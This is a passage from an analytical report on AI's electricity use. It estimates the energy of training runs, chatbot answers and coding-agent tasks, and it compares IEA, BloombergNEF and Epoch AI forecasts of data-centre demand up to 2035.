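| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Anthropic | 946 |
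| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 |

Each figure has about an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle could draw about 1.2 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads.

Growth at EPRI's rates would put the largest training run at roughly 340 to 570 megawatts by November 2026, so any of these sites could host it. Epoch AI finds that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and that the record computing capacity has doubled every seven months. The power record is thus growing 2.3 times a year, close to the historical growth in the power of training runs, and the computing record 3.3 times a year. Dividing the computing rate by the power rate gives an efficiency gain of about 43% a year, close to the 40% for leading chips.

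No run larger than Grok 4 is publicly known, and a site with room for one may be running many smaller jobs instead. Epoch AI, discussing why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, found that growth in training compute had slowed while construction continued, though it expected a return to the trend. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used around half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve users and run experiments.

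Plans for 2028 point towards the lower part of the forecast. The largest project that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2.3 gigawatts of computing load in the second quarter of that year. This fits EPRI's forecast of 1 to 2 gigawatts for a training run in 2028, but it is only about half of what the ten-month doubling would predict for the largest site. A curve fitted to the planned sites grows by 1.5 times a year, which would put the largest site at about 4.4 gigawatts by the start of 2030. Epoch AI warns that this is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the past trend rests on six records and construction dates are uncertain. If the largest site does have 4.4 gigawatts, a run at the low end of the 4–16 gigawatt range would need almost all of it, and a run near the top would almost certainly need several sites.

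### Training across several sites

To train one model at several sites, a developer gives each site different training text and regularly combines the resulting changes to the parameters. The sites need fast fibre-optic links, and chips may sit idle while the changes travel between sites. Google has trained Gemini models across data centres in more than one metropolitan area, and has reportedly built clusters whose sites are 15 to 50 miles apart, according to EPRI. In 2025 Anthropic predicted that leading runs would need networked clusters drawing 5 gigawatts by 2027, but gave no concrete plan for building one.

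Epoch AI's *AI energy use* summarises a design for a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. Each site would supply about 830 megawatts, roughly the computing load of Abilene today. According to the report behind that design, developers are still likely to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Spreading the work reduces the demand on any one grid connection but not the total energy, which increases when chips have to wait for distant sites. Reinforcement learning may be easier to spread out than pre-training, because chips can generate separate attempts with little communication.

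### What developers disclose

Developers of leading models rarely publish the energy used in training. Brookings attributes uncertainty about AI's energy use to opaque corporate disclosures and inconsistent methods. Some companies have published partial figures. The blogger Simon Willison reports that the French developer Mistral estimated its Large 2 model's footprint at 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and 281,000 cubic metres of water, in a study reviewed by two environmental consultancies. Those totals combine training with 18 months of use and aren't given in kilowatt-hours, so they aren't directly comparable with an estimate like the one for Grok 4.

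The EU AI Act goes further by requiring providers to document a model's energy use. The European Commission's AI Office can ask for the figure, but the provider doesn't have to publish it. The form that accompanies the EU's voluntary code of practice has a field for training energy in megawatt-hours. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

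The requirement refers to the energy consumption of the model, so it is unclear how much of the preceding research a provider must count. Based on the spending shares above, how much is counted could change the reported figure by a factor of four to ten. A megawatt-hour figure would be much more useful if providers also reported the chip-hours, the type of chip and the PUE, because an outsider could then check it.

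## Measuring the energy of an answer

The energy of an answer is calculated in the same way as the energy of a training run, except that each token takes 2N FLOP instead of 6N and chips have much lower utilisation when generating text.

### From FLOP to watt-hours

Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* gives the calculation for GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model in early 2025. OpenAI has not published the model's size, so Epoch AI assumed 100 billion active parameters, a deliberately high guess. For a 500-token answer, or about 400 words, the steps are:

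1. Arithmetic: 2 × 100 billion × 500 = 10¹⁴ FLOP.
2. Chip time: an H100 performs at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so at 10% utilisation the answer takes 1.01 seconds.
3. Energy: 1.01 seconds × 1,500 watts × 70% average draw = 1,060 watt-seconds, or 0.29 Wh.

The 1,500 watts include the chip's share of the server's power and 10–20% for the building, so the calculation needs no separate PUE factor. The chip works on many answers at once, so the user waits longer than the one second that is this answer's share of the chip's time.

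Utilisation is the least certain input. Epoch AI checked it against the prices that competing companies charge to run Llama 3.1 405B, an open model of known size. At full utilisation, renting the chips would cost 22 cents per million tokens, but the average price was $3.50. If the companies made no profit, their chips ran at about 6% of their maximum 8-bit speed, or 13% of the 16-bit maximum used above. Other plausible inputs give 0.1 to 4 Wh per answer.

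Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, avoided the utilisation guess by using measured output speeds:

energy = PUE × server power × output tokens ÷ tokens per second

A simulation sampled 10,000 combinations of answer length, power and PUE for open models with more than 200 billion parameters. The median energy per answer was 0.31 Wh, and half of the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. For a server with eight H100s, the median implies roughly 2,300 tokens a second. It is close to Epoch AI's figure partly by luck, because the typical answer here has 300 tokens, while Epoch AI's has 500. Per token, this estimate is about 75% higher.

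### Batch size, prompt length and output length

*Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much energy batching saves. The study ran a 27-billion-parameter model on a server with two Nvidia chips and recorded the power draw of the whole server, excluding cooling. The last column converts the results to a 500-token answer.

| Load | Tokens per second | Server power (watts) | Energy per 500 tokens (Wh) |
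|---|---|---|---|
| One request at a time | 48 | about 1,430 | 4.1 |
| 1 new request per second | 401 | 1,185 | 0.41 |
| 4 per second | 1,158 | 1,327 | 0.16 |
| 16 per second | 1,494 | 1,375 | 0.13 |

The server draws about the same power whether it answers one user or twenty, so the energy per answer falls by a factor of 32. The savings level off once the chips are busy. The first row comes from mathematics problems and the others from chat, but this difference affects the energy per answer much less than batching does.

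Processing a long prompt can take far more energy than generating the answer. Epoch AI estimates that a 10,000-token prompt raises the total for GPT-4o to about 2.5 Wh, and a 100,000-token prompt to almost 40 Wh. The second prompt is ten times as long but takes 16 times the energy because attention compute grows with the square of the prompt's length. Sparse attention would reduce this energy, and a service that keeps the key-value cache uses it only once per document, not for each follow-up question.

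Energy rises roughly in proportion to output length. Epoch AI's method gives an estimate of 2.9 Wh for a 5,000-token answer. Energy also depends on the model. Oviedo and colleagues' medians for ordinary answers range from 0.06 Wh for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.63 Wh for the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

### The published figures

Google has given the most detailed account of a commercial service's energy use. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh in May 2025, based on power measurements across the machines that serve it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh in a June 2025 blog post quoted by Willison, but gave no method. The most recent figure is Ostrovsky's July 2026 estimate of 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free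 chatbot.

| Source | Energy (Wh) | Type of figure | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues | 0.24 | Median, measured | Chips, servers, idle machines and building |
| OpenAI | 0.34 | Average, basis unknown | Not stated |
| Epoch AI | 0.3 | Typical answer, estimated | Chips, servers and building |
| Oviedo and colleagues | 0.31 | Median, estimated | Chips, busy servers and building |
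| Ostrovsky | 0.6 | Typical message, estimated | Use, plus a share of development |

Only the last figure includes any of the energy used to create the model. Epoch AI estimates that training a model like GPT-4o takes 20–25 megawatts for about three months, or roughly 49 GWh. Spread over nine months at a billion messages a day, that is roughly 0.18 Wh per message. Counting experiments and abandoned models would raise this figure, but sending another message doesn't increase the energy used to develop the model.

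### Chips, medians and test conditions

Many studies measure only the AI chips, because software can read their power directly. In Google's figure, the chips account for 0.14 Wh of the 0.24 Wh total. Processors and memory in the host computers add 0.06 Wh, and idle machines and building overhead add 0.02 Wh each. When Elsworth and colleagues counted only the chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres, they got 0.10 Wh. Luo and colleagues found that chip readings left out 41–45% of their server's energy, even before cooling. A chip-only figure must therefore be multiplied by about 1.7 to cover a whole facility.

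A median can also leave out most of the energy. If 99 prompts take 0.24 Wh each and one takes 50 Wh, the median is still 0.24 Wh, but the mean is 0.74 Wh, and only the mean gives the right total when multiplied by the number of prompts. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few prompts with many tokens, or on underused machines, distort the mean. They ranked Google's models by average energy per prompt and took the average for the model that served the middle prompt, so the result doesn't depend on how much more energy the models above it use.

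Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion ordinary queries use 0.73 GWh, an average of 0.73 Wh each, which is more than twice their median. The difference comes from long answers and from a 31% allowance for networking, spare servers and uneven demand. If one query in ten is a long reasoning query, the total rises to 1.7 GWh, although the median query is still an ordinary one.

Laboratory tests often overstate energy use because they send one request at a time. Oviedo and colleagues conclude that widely cited figures from such tests are 4 to 20 times too high. One benchmark, AI Energy Score, measured 1.72 Wh per query for Llama 3.1 70B. Adjusted to 8-bit numbers, this is 1.01 Wh, or 11 times the 0.09 Wh that Oviedo and colleagues estimate. According to Epoch AI, the well-known claim of 3 Wh per ChatGPT query had other faults too, since it assumed older chips running at full rated power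 and 2,000 tokens per answer.

Oviedo and colleagues all work for Microsoft, which sells AI services, but independent tests under realistic load support their conclusion. Two of these tests gave 0.21 Wh for Llama 3.1 405B after adjustment to the same number format, below the Microsoft estimate of 0.39 Wh. The correction, which divides high figures by 4 to 20, applies only to tests without batching.

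### Long reasoning and agents

Oviedo and colleagues estimate 3.91 Wh per query for long reasoning, which has a median of 5,000 output tokens. This is about 13 times their figure for ordinary chat. Half of the results lie between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh. In the *Joule* version, they attribute the rise to the extra tokens and to servers handling fewer requests at once. The true increase may be larger, because they assumed that output speed stays constant beyond 4,000 tokens, but in practice it declines.

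When Luo and colleagues switched on reasoning, their model wrote 75% more tokens per AIME problem and used 76% more energy. The energy per token changed by less than 1%, so on a given system, reasoning uses more energy almost entirely because the output is longer.

An agent calls the model repeatedly, and each call adds to the text the next one must read. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* puts an agentic request with reasoning at around 50 Wh, compared with 1.14 Wh for the same model without reasoning. The estimate covers four to six calls to a 70-billion-parameter model. It includes only the chips, so it is too low for a whole facility. But the IEA scaled it up from AI Energy Score, whose tests don't use batching, and this pushes the estimate too high. The second error is probably larger, so 50 Wh may be too high for six calls, though coding agents often make many more.

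Luo and colleagues ran an agent on 50 software-repair tasks and measured the server's energy use. Each task took about 830 Wh and produced an average of about 51,000 output tokens, which is 63 times as much energy per output token as batched chat. At the batched rate, the same number of tokens would take only 13 Wh, though this leaves out the extra energy of reading long contexts. The chips sat nearly idle whenever the agent ran tests or shell commands, while the rest of the server kept drawing power. A commercial service would use that idle time for other customers.

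Outsiders cannot meter the energy a commercial agent uses, so researchers estimate it from token counts. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of personal use of Anthropic's Claude Code. The 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens, and used an estimated 170 kWh (range 70 to 330), or about 150 Wh per prompt. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, similarly scaled up Epoch AI's figures, and Hausfather reports the result as 41 Wh for a median session.

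*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) followed one engineer's use of Claude Code for ten weeks and found that 95% of the tokens were cached context, which is text the agent had already processed. The model read 260 cached tokens for every token it wrote. The energy estimate therefore depends mainly on the energy assumed for reading each cached token. For a typical request with 153,000 cached tokens, the estimate is 0.66 Wh if those reads use no energy, 11.5 Wh if they use only the energy of the attention step, and 30.1 Wh if they use as much energy as processing new text.

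| Source | Unit of work | Energy (Wh) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | Request, 4–6 calls | 50 | Chips only, scaled from a benchmark |
| Couch | Median session, 24 calls | 41 | Token counts |
| The Climate Brink | Prompt, about 12 calls | 150 (60–290) | Token counts |
| Vartziotis and colleagues | Task, about 5 calls | 13 or 330 | Token counts, two methods |
| Luo and colleagues | Software-repair task | 830 | Metered server, one task at a time |

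Vartziotis and colleagues estimated the energy used for the same ten weeks of work in two ways. EcoLogits, an existing calculator that ignores the prompt, gave about 10 kWh, while their own method gave about 250 kWh. Per million tokens, their method gives 250 Wh, compared with 53 Wh in Hausfather's central estimate and 69 Wh in Couch's. Nobody has checked EcoLogits or Vartziotis and colleagues' own method against metered energy for such long contexts. The safest conclusion is that an agentic coding task takes tens to hundreds of watt-hours, or roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much as a chat message.

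Users have some control over energy use. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting each task with an empty context would have saved about 60% of the energy. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) reports that more elaborate agent set-ups generally used more energy, but their performance rarely improved in proportion. A small model can use far less energy but fails more often. In *AgentStop* (2026), a model with 3 billion active parameters on a consumer device used about 3 Wh per failed coding task but solved only 19% of the tasks.

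### A light user's day and a heavy user's day

The table compares someone who asks a chatbot ten questions with a programmer who uses an agent about as often as Hausfather did. It leaves out the energy used to develop the models.

| | Energy each (Wh) | Light user | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 0.3 | 10 | 20 |
| Long reasoning answers | 3.9 | 0 | 5 |
| Coding-agent prompts | 150 | 0 | 20 |
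| Total for the day | | 3 Wh | 3,030 Wh |
| Share of an average US home's electricity | | 0.01% | 10% |

The heavy user uses about 1,000 times as much electricity as the light one, and the agent accounts for 99% of the heavy user's total. The ratio is between about 400 and 1,900 across Hausfather's range for each prompt. If a service had one such programmer for every thousand light users, the programmer would account for about half of its electricity use. Hausfather used an estimated 11 kWh on his heaviest day, when several agents analysed a large set of geographical data in parallel.

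The light user's choice of chatbot or length of question hardly affects a household's electricity use, but the heavy user's AI consumes an amount comparable to a large appliance. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) gives average electricity use in the European Union as 17 kWh per person per day, including industry and offices. The heavy user's AI would equal 18% of that.

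### How fast energy per task is falling

The IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. This figure compares tasks of the same kind, such as answering a simple text question, but allows the model to change. A developer can achieve much of the gain by switching to a smaller model that has become good enough. Better chips explain only a small part, since the IEA puts their improvement at 30–40% a year.

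Google reports an even faster fall in energy per median prompt, of 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier. But a 33-fold fall to 0.24 Wh implies that the median prompt used 7.9 Wh in May 2024, more than twice the 3 Wh that Epoch AI considers too high for ChatGPT. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect an inefficient starting point. Google's method of calculating the median could also exaggerate the fall, because the figure drops suddenly when a smaller model starts serving the middle prompt. Google used the same statistic for the same product throughout, but users' questions and the length of the answers could have changed.

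Comparing models at the same level of ability is more useful for judging progress. The closest figure is Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year, although it measures money instead of energy.

The tenfold rate is unlikely to last for long. Batching and higher utilisation have natural limits, and a developer that already uses them can't gain the same factor again. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that improvements already in use or close to it could cut energy per query by a further factor of 8 to 20. Their lower figure combines a gain of 1.5 times from hardware, 2 times from how services are run and 2.5 times from models. At the IEA's rate, the whole reduction would take only 11 to 16 months.

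Meanwhile, people are giving AI larger tasks. A 150 Wh agent prompt uses 500 times as much energy as a 0.3 Wh chat message, which cancels almost three years of tenfold annual efficiency gains. Energy use per user can therefore rise even if the energy needed for a given task falls quickly.

### What companies do not disclose

No AI company has published a comparison of its own models' energy use, according to Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026). Hausfather notes that Anthropic has published no figures per prompt or per token. OpenAI published a single number without the answer length, the hardware or the mix of models. Google explained its method well but did not publish the mean, the number of tokens or any figure for agents, images or video. Mistral reported 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent for a 400-token answer, which outsiders can't convert into watt-hours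 without knowing the source of the electricity and the share of emissions from making the hardware.

Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* estimates the energy per token of closed models by comparing their observed performance with that of open models on known hardware and using the closest matches. Heatmap News reports that, in these estimates, the larger models from Anthropic and OpenAI used nearly four times as much energy as the smaller ones. The dashboard uses the same number of tokens for every model, so it doesn't show the extra energy used by a model that writes longer answers. It also can't show how full a company's batches are, which changed the energy per token many times over in Luo and colleagues' measurements.

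The largest omission in the companies' disclosures is how they will use the data centres they plan to build. The IEA calculates that ten billion queries a day, at a high estimate of 1 Wh each, would use about 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres used in 2025. Training, video, agents and business uses must therefore account for most of the planned capacity, but no company that has published a figure per query has said how it will divide its capacity among them.

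## Forecasting the electricity demand of AI

Analysts forecast AI's electricity demand by counting the chips and servers that manufacturers ship, counting the data centres that developers build or announce, or extrapolating past growth. Many forecasts combine these methods because they have different sources of error. Analysts cannot get a national total by adding up chatbot messages and training runs, because they lack a breakdown of how companies use their data centres.

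### Counting chips and servers

The IEA starts from shipments of servers, using market researchers' figures for past years and their projections for the next five. For each type of server, it calculates

average power = (maximum power − idle power) × share of computing capacity in use + idle power

It then adds storage and network equipment, and multiplies by PUE.

Suppose a server draws 3 kilowatts when idle and at most 10 kilowatts (invented figures). If customers use half its computing capacity, it averages 6.5 kilowatts. If they use 80%, it averages 8.6 kilowatts, so electricity use rises by about a third without any new servers. This kind of change can't be seen in shipment figures. The IEA relies on American estimates of how heavily operators use their servers.

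Counts of chips sold can also overstate electricity demand, because some of the chips are not running yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but that only 12 to 16 million were in operation. The rest were probably in transit or awaiting installation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database may also understate demand, because it covers only five large chip designers, though they account for most of the world's AI compute.

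The allowance for other equipment matters even more. Epoch AI multiplies the chips' demand of about 12 GW by 2.5, which gives a total of about 30 GW for the end of 2025.

### Counting sites and grid requests

Researchers can also locate the data centers themselves. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database uses satellite images and permits, and by September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. An earlier survey, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), listed more than 500 systems but covered only 10–20% of total capacity. A world total based on known sites therefore includes a large estimate for the unknown ones.

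Lists of planned sites tend to be too long. Introl's *BloombergNEF Raises Data Center Power Forecast 36% to 106 GW* reports that some experts suspect developers of filing several requests for the same facility, sometimes with different utilities. In Texas, the queue of large users waiting for a grid connection grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026, according to the IEA. The state's record total demand is 85 GW. Data centres accounted for about 160 GW of the requests, 18 times the 8.9 GW that the research company BloombergNEF estimates the state's data centres totalled at the end of 2025.

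Developers withdraw many requests for grid connections when they have to commit money to them. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) describes an Ohio utility whose connection queue fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW after it introduced a special tariff for large users. Some of the developers who withdrew may have built elsewhere, so the drop doesn't show that all of those projects were speculative.

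Announcements of new data centres are least reliable in countries that have few of them. The Middle East had about 0.4 GW of capacity in 2025 and almost 10 GW in planning. The IEA's central forecast for 2030 is 0.7 GW, so a single large project could more than double that figure.

### Extending a trend

Extrapolation needs the least data, but it assumes that whatever drove past growth will continue. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Another five years at that rate would raise their annual use from 155 TWh to about 1,180 TWh, 2.5 times the IEA's forecast for 2030.

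Growth trends for individual companies break down even sooner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives OpenAI's capacity as 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. If that capacity kept tripling every year, OpenAI alone would have about 460 GW by the end of 2030, twice what the IEA expects for all the world's data centres. Epoch AI also considers a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their compute would exceed the world total in less than six years, so at least one of the trends has to change.

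The number of users is also a poor guide to electricity demand. The IEA reports that the main model providers tripled their active users and increased their revenue fivefold in about a year, while electricity use at AI-focused sites rose by only 50%. A forecast that assumed constant electricity use per user would have been far too high. The same assumption could lead to a forecast that is far too low in a year when many users switch from chatbots to coding agents.

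IFP, a US think tank, compared several methods of forecasting the growth in AI's power needs. The forecasts ranged from 60% to 330% of the expected growth in US electricity generation.

### Demand in 2025 and the forecast for 2030

The IEA's April 2026 report, *Key questions on energy and AI*, estimates that data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, up 17% from 2024 and about 1.5% of the world's electricity. AI-focused sites accounted for roughly three-quarters of the increase. In the IEA's central forecast, the Base Case, the total reaches about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3% of world demand.

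| | 2025 (TWh) | 2030 (TWh) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 485 | 945 | 14% |
| AI-focused sites | 155 | 465 | 25% |
| Other sites | 330 | 480 | 8% |
| United States | 224 | 426 | 14% |
| China | 117 | 277 | 19% |
| Europe | 72 | 114 | 10% |

The 155 TWh only approximates the electricity used by AI, because ordinary data centres also run some AI models and AI-focused sites can do other work. Our World in Data warns that the distinction between the two is imprecise, but uses the figure to estimate that AI accounts for about 0.5% of world electricity use.

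The IEA expects data centres to account for less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand by 2030. In its forecast for the whole electricity sector, they account for about half of the growth in US demand. Data centres use about 5% of the electricity in the United States and more than 20% in Ireland.

In a shorter-term forecast, the consulting firm Gartner expects data centers to use 565 TWh worldwide in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *BNEF nearly doubles its US data center power forecast to 194GW* (2026). The IEA's average growth rate would give a similar total, about 554 TWh. Gartner's growth rate of 26% is much higher than the IEA's because Gartner starts from a lower 2025 figure of about 450 TWh.

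### Why forecasts for 2035 differ twofold

The IEA publishes three alternatives to its Base Case. Lift-Off assumes that people adopt AI faster and that suppliers overcome shortages of chips and grid connections. High Efficiency assumes the same demand for AI services as the Base Case but more efficient models and hardware. In Headwinds, adoption is slower and companies struggle to earn money from AI.

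| Forecast | 2030 (TWh) | 2035 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| IEA Headwinds | 833 | 942 |
| IEA High Efficiency | 868 | 1,013 |
| IEA Base Case | 945 | 1,193 |
| IEA Lift-Off | 1,008 | 1,637 |
| BloombergNEF | – | 2,354 |

BloombergNEF's forecast for 2035, from November 2026, is almost twice the IEA's Base Case and 44% above its Lift-Off Case. The forecasts differ mainly in how long rapid growth lasts. If demand kept growing at the 2025 rate of 17% for ten years, it would rise from the IEA's figure of 485 TWh to about 2,330 TWh, very close to BloombergNEF's forecast. In the Base Case, growth slows to less than 5% a year after 2030.

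The IEA calls its figures for 2035 exploratory and says demand could exceed them. It also expects the physical limits on construction to ease after 2030, which makes such a sharp slowdown then hard to justify. But growth of 17% a year for a decade would also be unusual, since the IEA's figures show average growth of 12% a year from 2020 to 2025.

Part of the gap may come from different starting points. BloombergNEF describes its forecast as a fourfold rise, which would put current use at about 590 TWh, a fifth above the IEA's figure for 2025. BloombergNEF also says data centres will use 7% of the world's electricity in 2035, which implies world demand of 31,000 to 36,000 TWh, but the IEA expects demand to reach 33,600 TWh as early as 2030. If world demand kept growing at the rate the IEA forecasts, BloombergNEF's 2,354 TWh would be about 6% of the total in 2035.

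### Forecasts for the United States

Most American forecasts are for capacity rather than consumption. In July 2026, BloombergNEF published two capacity forecasts, which Utility Dive compares. The base forecast includes projects BloombergNEF considers likely to go ahead, and the other starts from expected deliveries of AI chips.

| Forecast | US data-centre capacity in 2030 (GW) |
|---|---|
| IEA Base Case | 100 |
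| BloombergNEF, likely projects | 118 |
| BloombergNEF, chip deliveries | 160 |
| S&P | more than 180 |

The IEA's forecast and BloombergNEF's second forecast both start from hardware shipments but differ by 60 GW. Counting equipment makes current demand easier to measure, but forecasters still have to guess future sales. Some of the difference may also come from definitions. The IEA counts only installed equipment, while a list of projects may count a building's full design capacity even when it is half empty.

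In BloombergNEF's base forecast, data-centre capacity reaches 194 GW in 2035. BloombergNEF expects data centres to use 12% of US electricity in 2030 and 20% in 2035. If the country uses 4,500 to 4,900 TWh in 2030, data centres would use 540 to 590 TWh of it. The 118 GW of capacity forecast for 2030 would use 1,034 TWh at full power all year, so the forecast implies that data centres will average 52–57% of their capacity. The IEA's figures imply 49%.

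To reach 118 GW, developers would have to add about 14 GW a year, twice the most they have ever connected to the US grid in one year.

### Two totals for the same year

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* puts data centres' electricity use in 2025 at 788 TWh, 303 TWh more than the IEA does. Our World in Data attributes most of the gap to cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA leaves out but the Energy Institute's figure, which comes from S&P, includes. Mining probably uses 150 to 200 TWh a year, or between half and two-thirds of the difference.

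Different methods probably explain the other 100 to 150 TWh. S&P starts from the capacity of data centres and assumes how much of it operators use, whereas the IEA estimates the consumption of the equipment. The IEA counts 114 GW of installed capacity in 2025, which would use 999 TWh if it ran at full power all year. Its estimate of 485 TWh therefore implies that data centres used just under half of their capacity on average. If S&P assumed average use of about 61% of the same capacity, that would explain the rest of the gap. Neither organisation has published enough detail to show whether this is the reason.

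The two sources agree much better on growth. From 2020 to 2025, the Energy Institute's total rose by 14% a year and the IEA's by 12%. Either series can show a trend, but mixing them is misleading. Comparing the Energy Institute's 788 TWh in 2025 with the IEA's 945 TWh in 2030 would suggest growth of less than 4% a year.

### From 30 GW to 155 TWh

Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW of AI capacity may also be compatible with the IEA's figure of 155 TWh a year for AI-focused data centres. At full power all year, 30 GW would use 263 TWh. The IEA's figure is equivalent to an average of 17.7 GW, or 59% of that capacity.

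However, 30 GW is the capacity at the end of a year of rapid growth. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled during 2025. Leading chips do about 40% more arithmetic per watt each year, so the power needed to run that compute must have roughly doubled. The table shows how this changes the result.

| Assumption | Average capacity in 2025 (GW) | Share in use, from 155 TWh |
|---|---|---|
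| All 30 GW ran from January | 30 | 59% |
| Capacity doubled steadily during the year | 21.6 | 82% |
| The same, with chips starting three months after sale | 18.2 | 97% |

The last row uses the most realistic timing, but its result is too high because servers rarely average near their maximum power. If they averaged three-quarters of it, as Epoch AI assumes for training, 18.2 GW would use about 120 TWh. The IEA's figure is about 30% higher, possibly because AI-focused sites also contain ordinary servers and some use chips that Epoch AI doesn't track.

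The two estimates are therefore compatible, given how uncertain both are. The 59% figure is useful for converting year-end capacity into that year's consumption while capacity is doubling annually. It would be too low for a year in which capacity hardly grew, and it doesn't measure chip utilization.

### Training, experiments and inference

Forecasters want to know how much of the electricity goes to training and how much to inference, because inference grows with use, while training depends more on developers' research budgets. The best evidence is on OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that the company split its compute about equally between research and inference in 2025, after using more for research than for inference in 2024.

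Final training runs are a small part of the research half. If they still took the 9.6% of research spending that Denain and Wu found for 2024, OpenAI's compute was divided roughly like this:

| Use | Share of OpenAI's compute in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Inference for customers | 50% |
| Experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models | 45% |
| Final training runs | 5% |

Research received a smaller share but did not shrink, because OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 GW in 2025. Half of 1.9 GW is more than the company had in total a year earlier.

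The IEA goes further and says that most of AI's energy use worldwide has shifted decisively from training to inference. Our World in Data also thinks that inference dominates, and notes that training Grok 4 took only about 0.2% of the electricity that AI-focused sites used in 2025. This is weak evidence, because the figure leaves out experiments and the training of every other model.

Even if OpenAI splits its compute evenly between research and inference, inference could still use more compute than research worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs open models, or systems that recommend videos and choose advertisements. If the five had 45% and used half of it for research, and everyone else used a quarter of theirs for research (an invented figure), research would take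 36% of the world total and inference 64%.

These are shares of compute, and the shares of electricity may differ because some jobs keep chips busier than others. The categories also overlap, because chips that generate attempts for reinforcement learning do the same work as chips used for inference.

### What past forecasts got wrong

The best-known failed forecast was far too high. In a 1999 *Forbes* article, "Dig more coal – the PCs are coming", Peter Huber and Mark Mills projected that the digital economy would use half of America's electricity within about a decade. Data centres still use only about 5% of the country's electricity today.

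A more careful forecast was also too high. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency warned that American data centres could use more than 100 TWh by 2011 if efficiency trends did not change. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory later estimated that they used only about 70 TWh in 2014. Operators had moved work from small server rooms to large, efficient data centres and made fuller use of each server. Eric Masanet and colleagues found in a 2020 study in *Science* that the world's data centres used only 6% more electricity in 2018 than in 2010, although the amount of computing had risen 6.5-fold.

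Recent forecasts have more often been too low than too high. US capacity at the end of 2025 was 16% above BloombergNEF's forecast, and capacity in Texas was 20% above. BloombergNEF has also raised its forecast of US capacity in 2035. *Data center boom may need 36% more power than previously thought* (Marshall, 2025) reported a rise from 78 to 106 GW, and by July 2026 the forecast was 194 GW, 2.5 times the first figure. BloombergNEF's forecast for 2030 rose by 52% between December 2025 and July 2026. The IEA has barely changed its Base Case for 2030 since April 2025, and demand in 2025 grew as it expected.

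Early forecasters underestimated efficiency gains, while recent ones underestimated how much developers would build. Either error could happen again, so the range between the IEA's cases for 2030, from 833 to 1,008 TWh, understates the uncertainty. The top of that range is only 7% above the Base Case, and BloombergNEF's error for 2025 was more than twice that.

A range of about 700 to 1,400 TWh would fit the record better. Demand would reach only 700 TWh if AI-focused sites grew no faster than the IEA expects other data centres to grow. The upper figure is about 50% above the Base Case, which matches the size of BloombergNEF's latest revision to its 2030 forecast. The lower end is less likely because developers are already building much of the capacity for 2030. The central forecasts of the IEA and BloombergNEF for 2035 differ by a factor of two, so the range for that year should be wider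 than a factor of two.

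## Judging whether power, chips and money can keep up

Forecasts of AI's electricity demand depend on how long developers can keep building at the present pace, which is limited by supplies of power, chips and money. Judging whether each supply can keep up means comparing its current growth with the growth needed to keep compute on trend, and considering what could replace it.

### How fast each input must grow

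As with power, the growth in the chips and money used for a training run equals the growth in compute divided by the growth in run length and by the gain in efficiency.

Epoch AI finds that compute for the largest language-model runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. The table uses the same growth rates as before for run length (26% a year) and arithmetic per watt (40% a year). Arithmetic per dollar spent on AI chips has grown by 49% a year, according to Somala of Epoch AI. Of these three trends, only longer runs reduce the growth needed in computing capacity.

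| Input to the largest run | Needed if compute grows 4 times a year | Needed if compute grows 5 times a year | Recent yearly growth at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2.3 times | 2.8 times | 2.3 times (largest site) |
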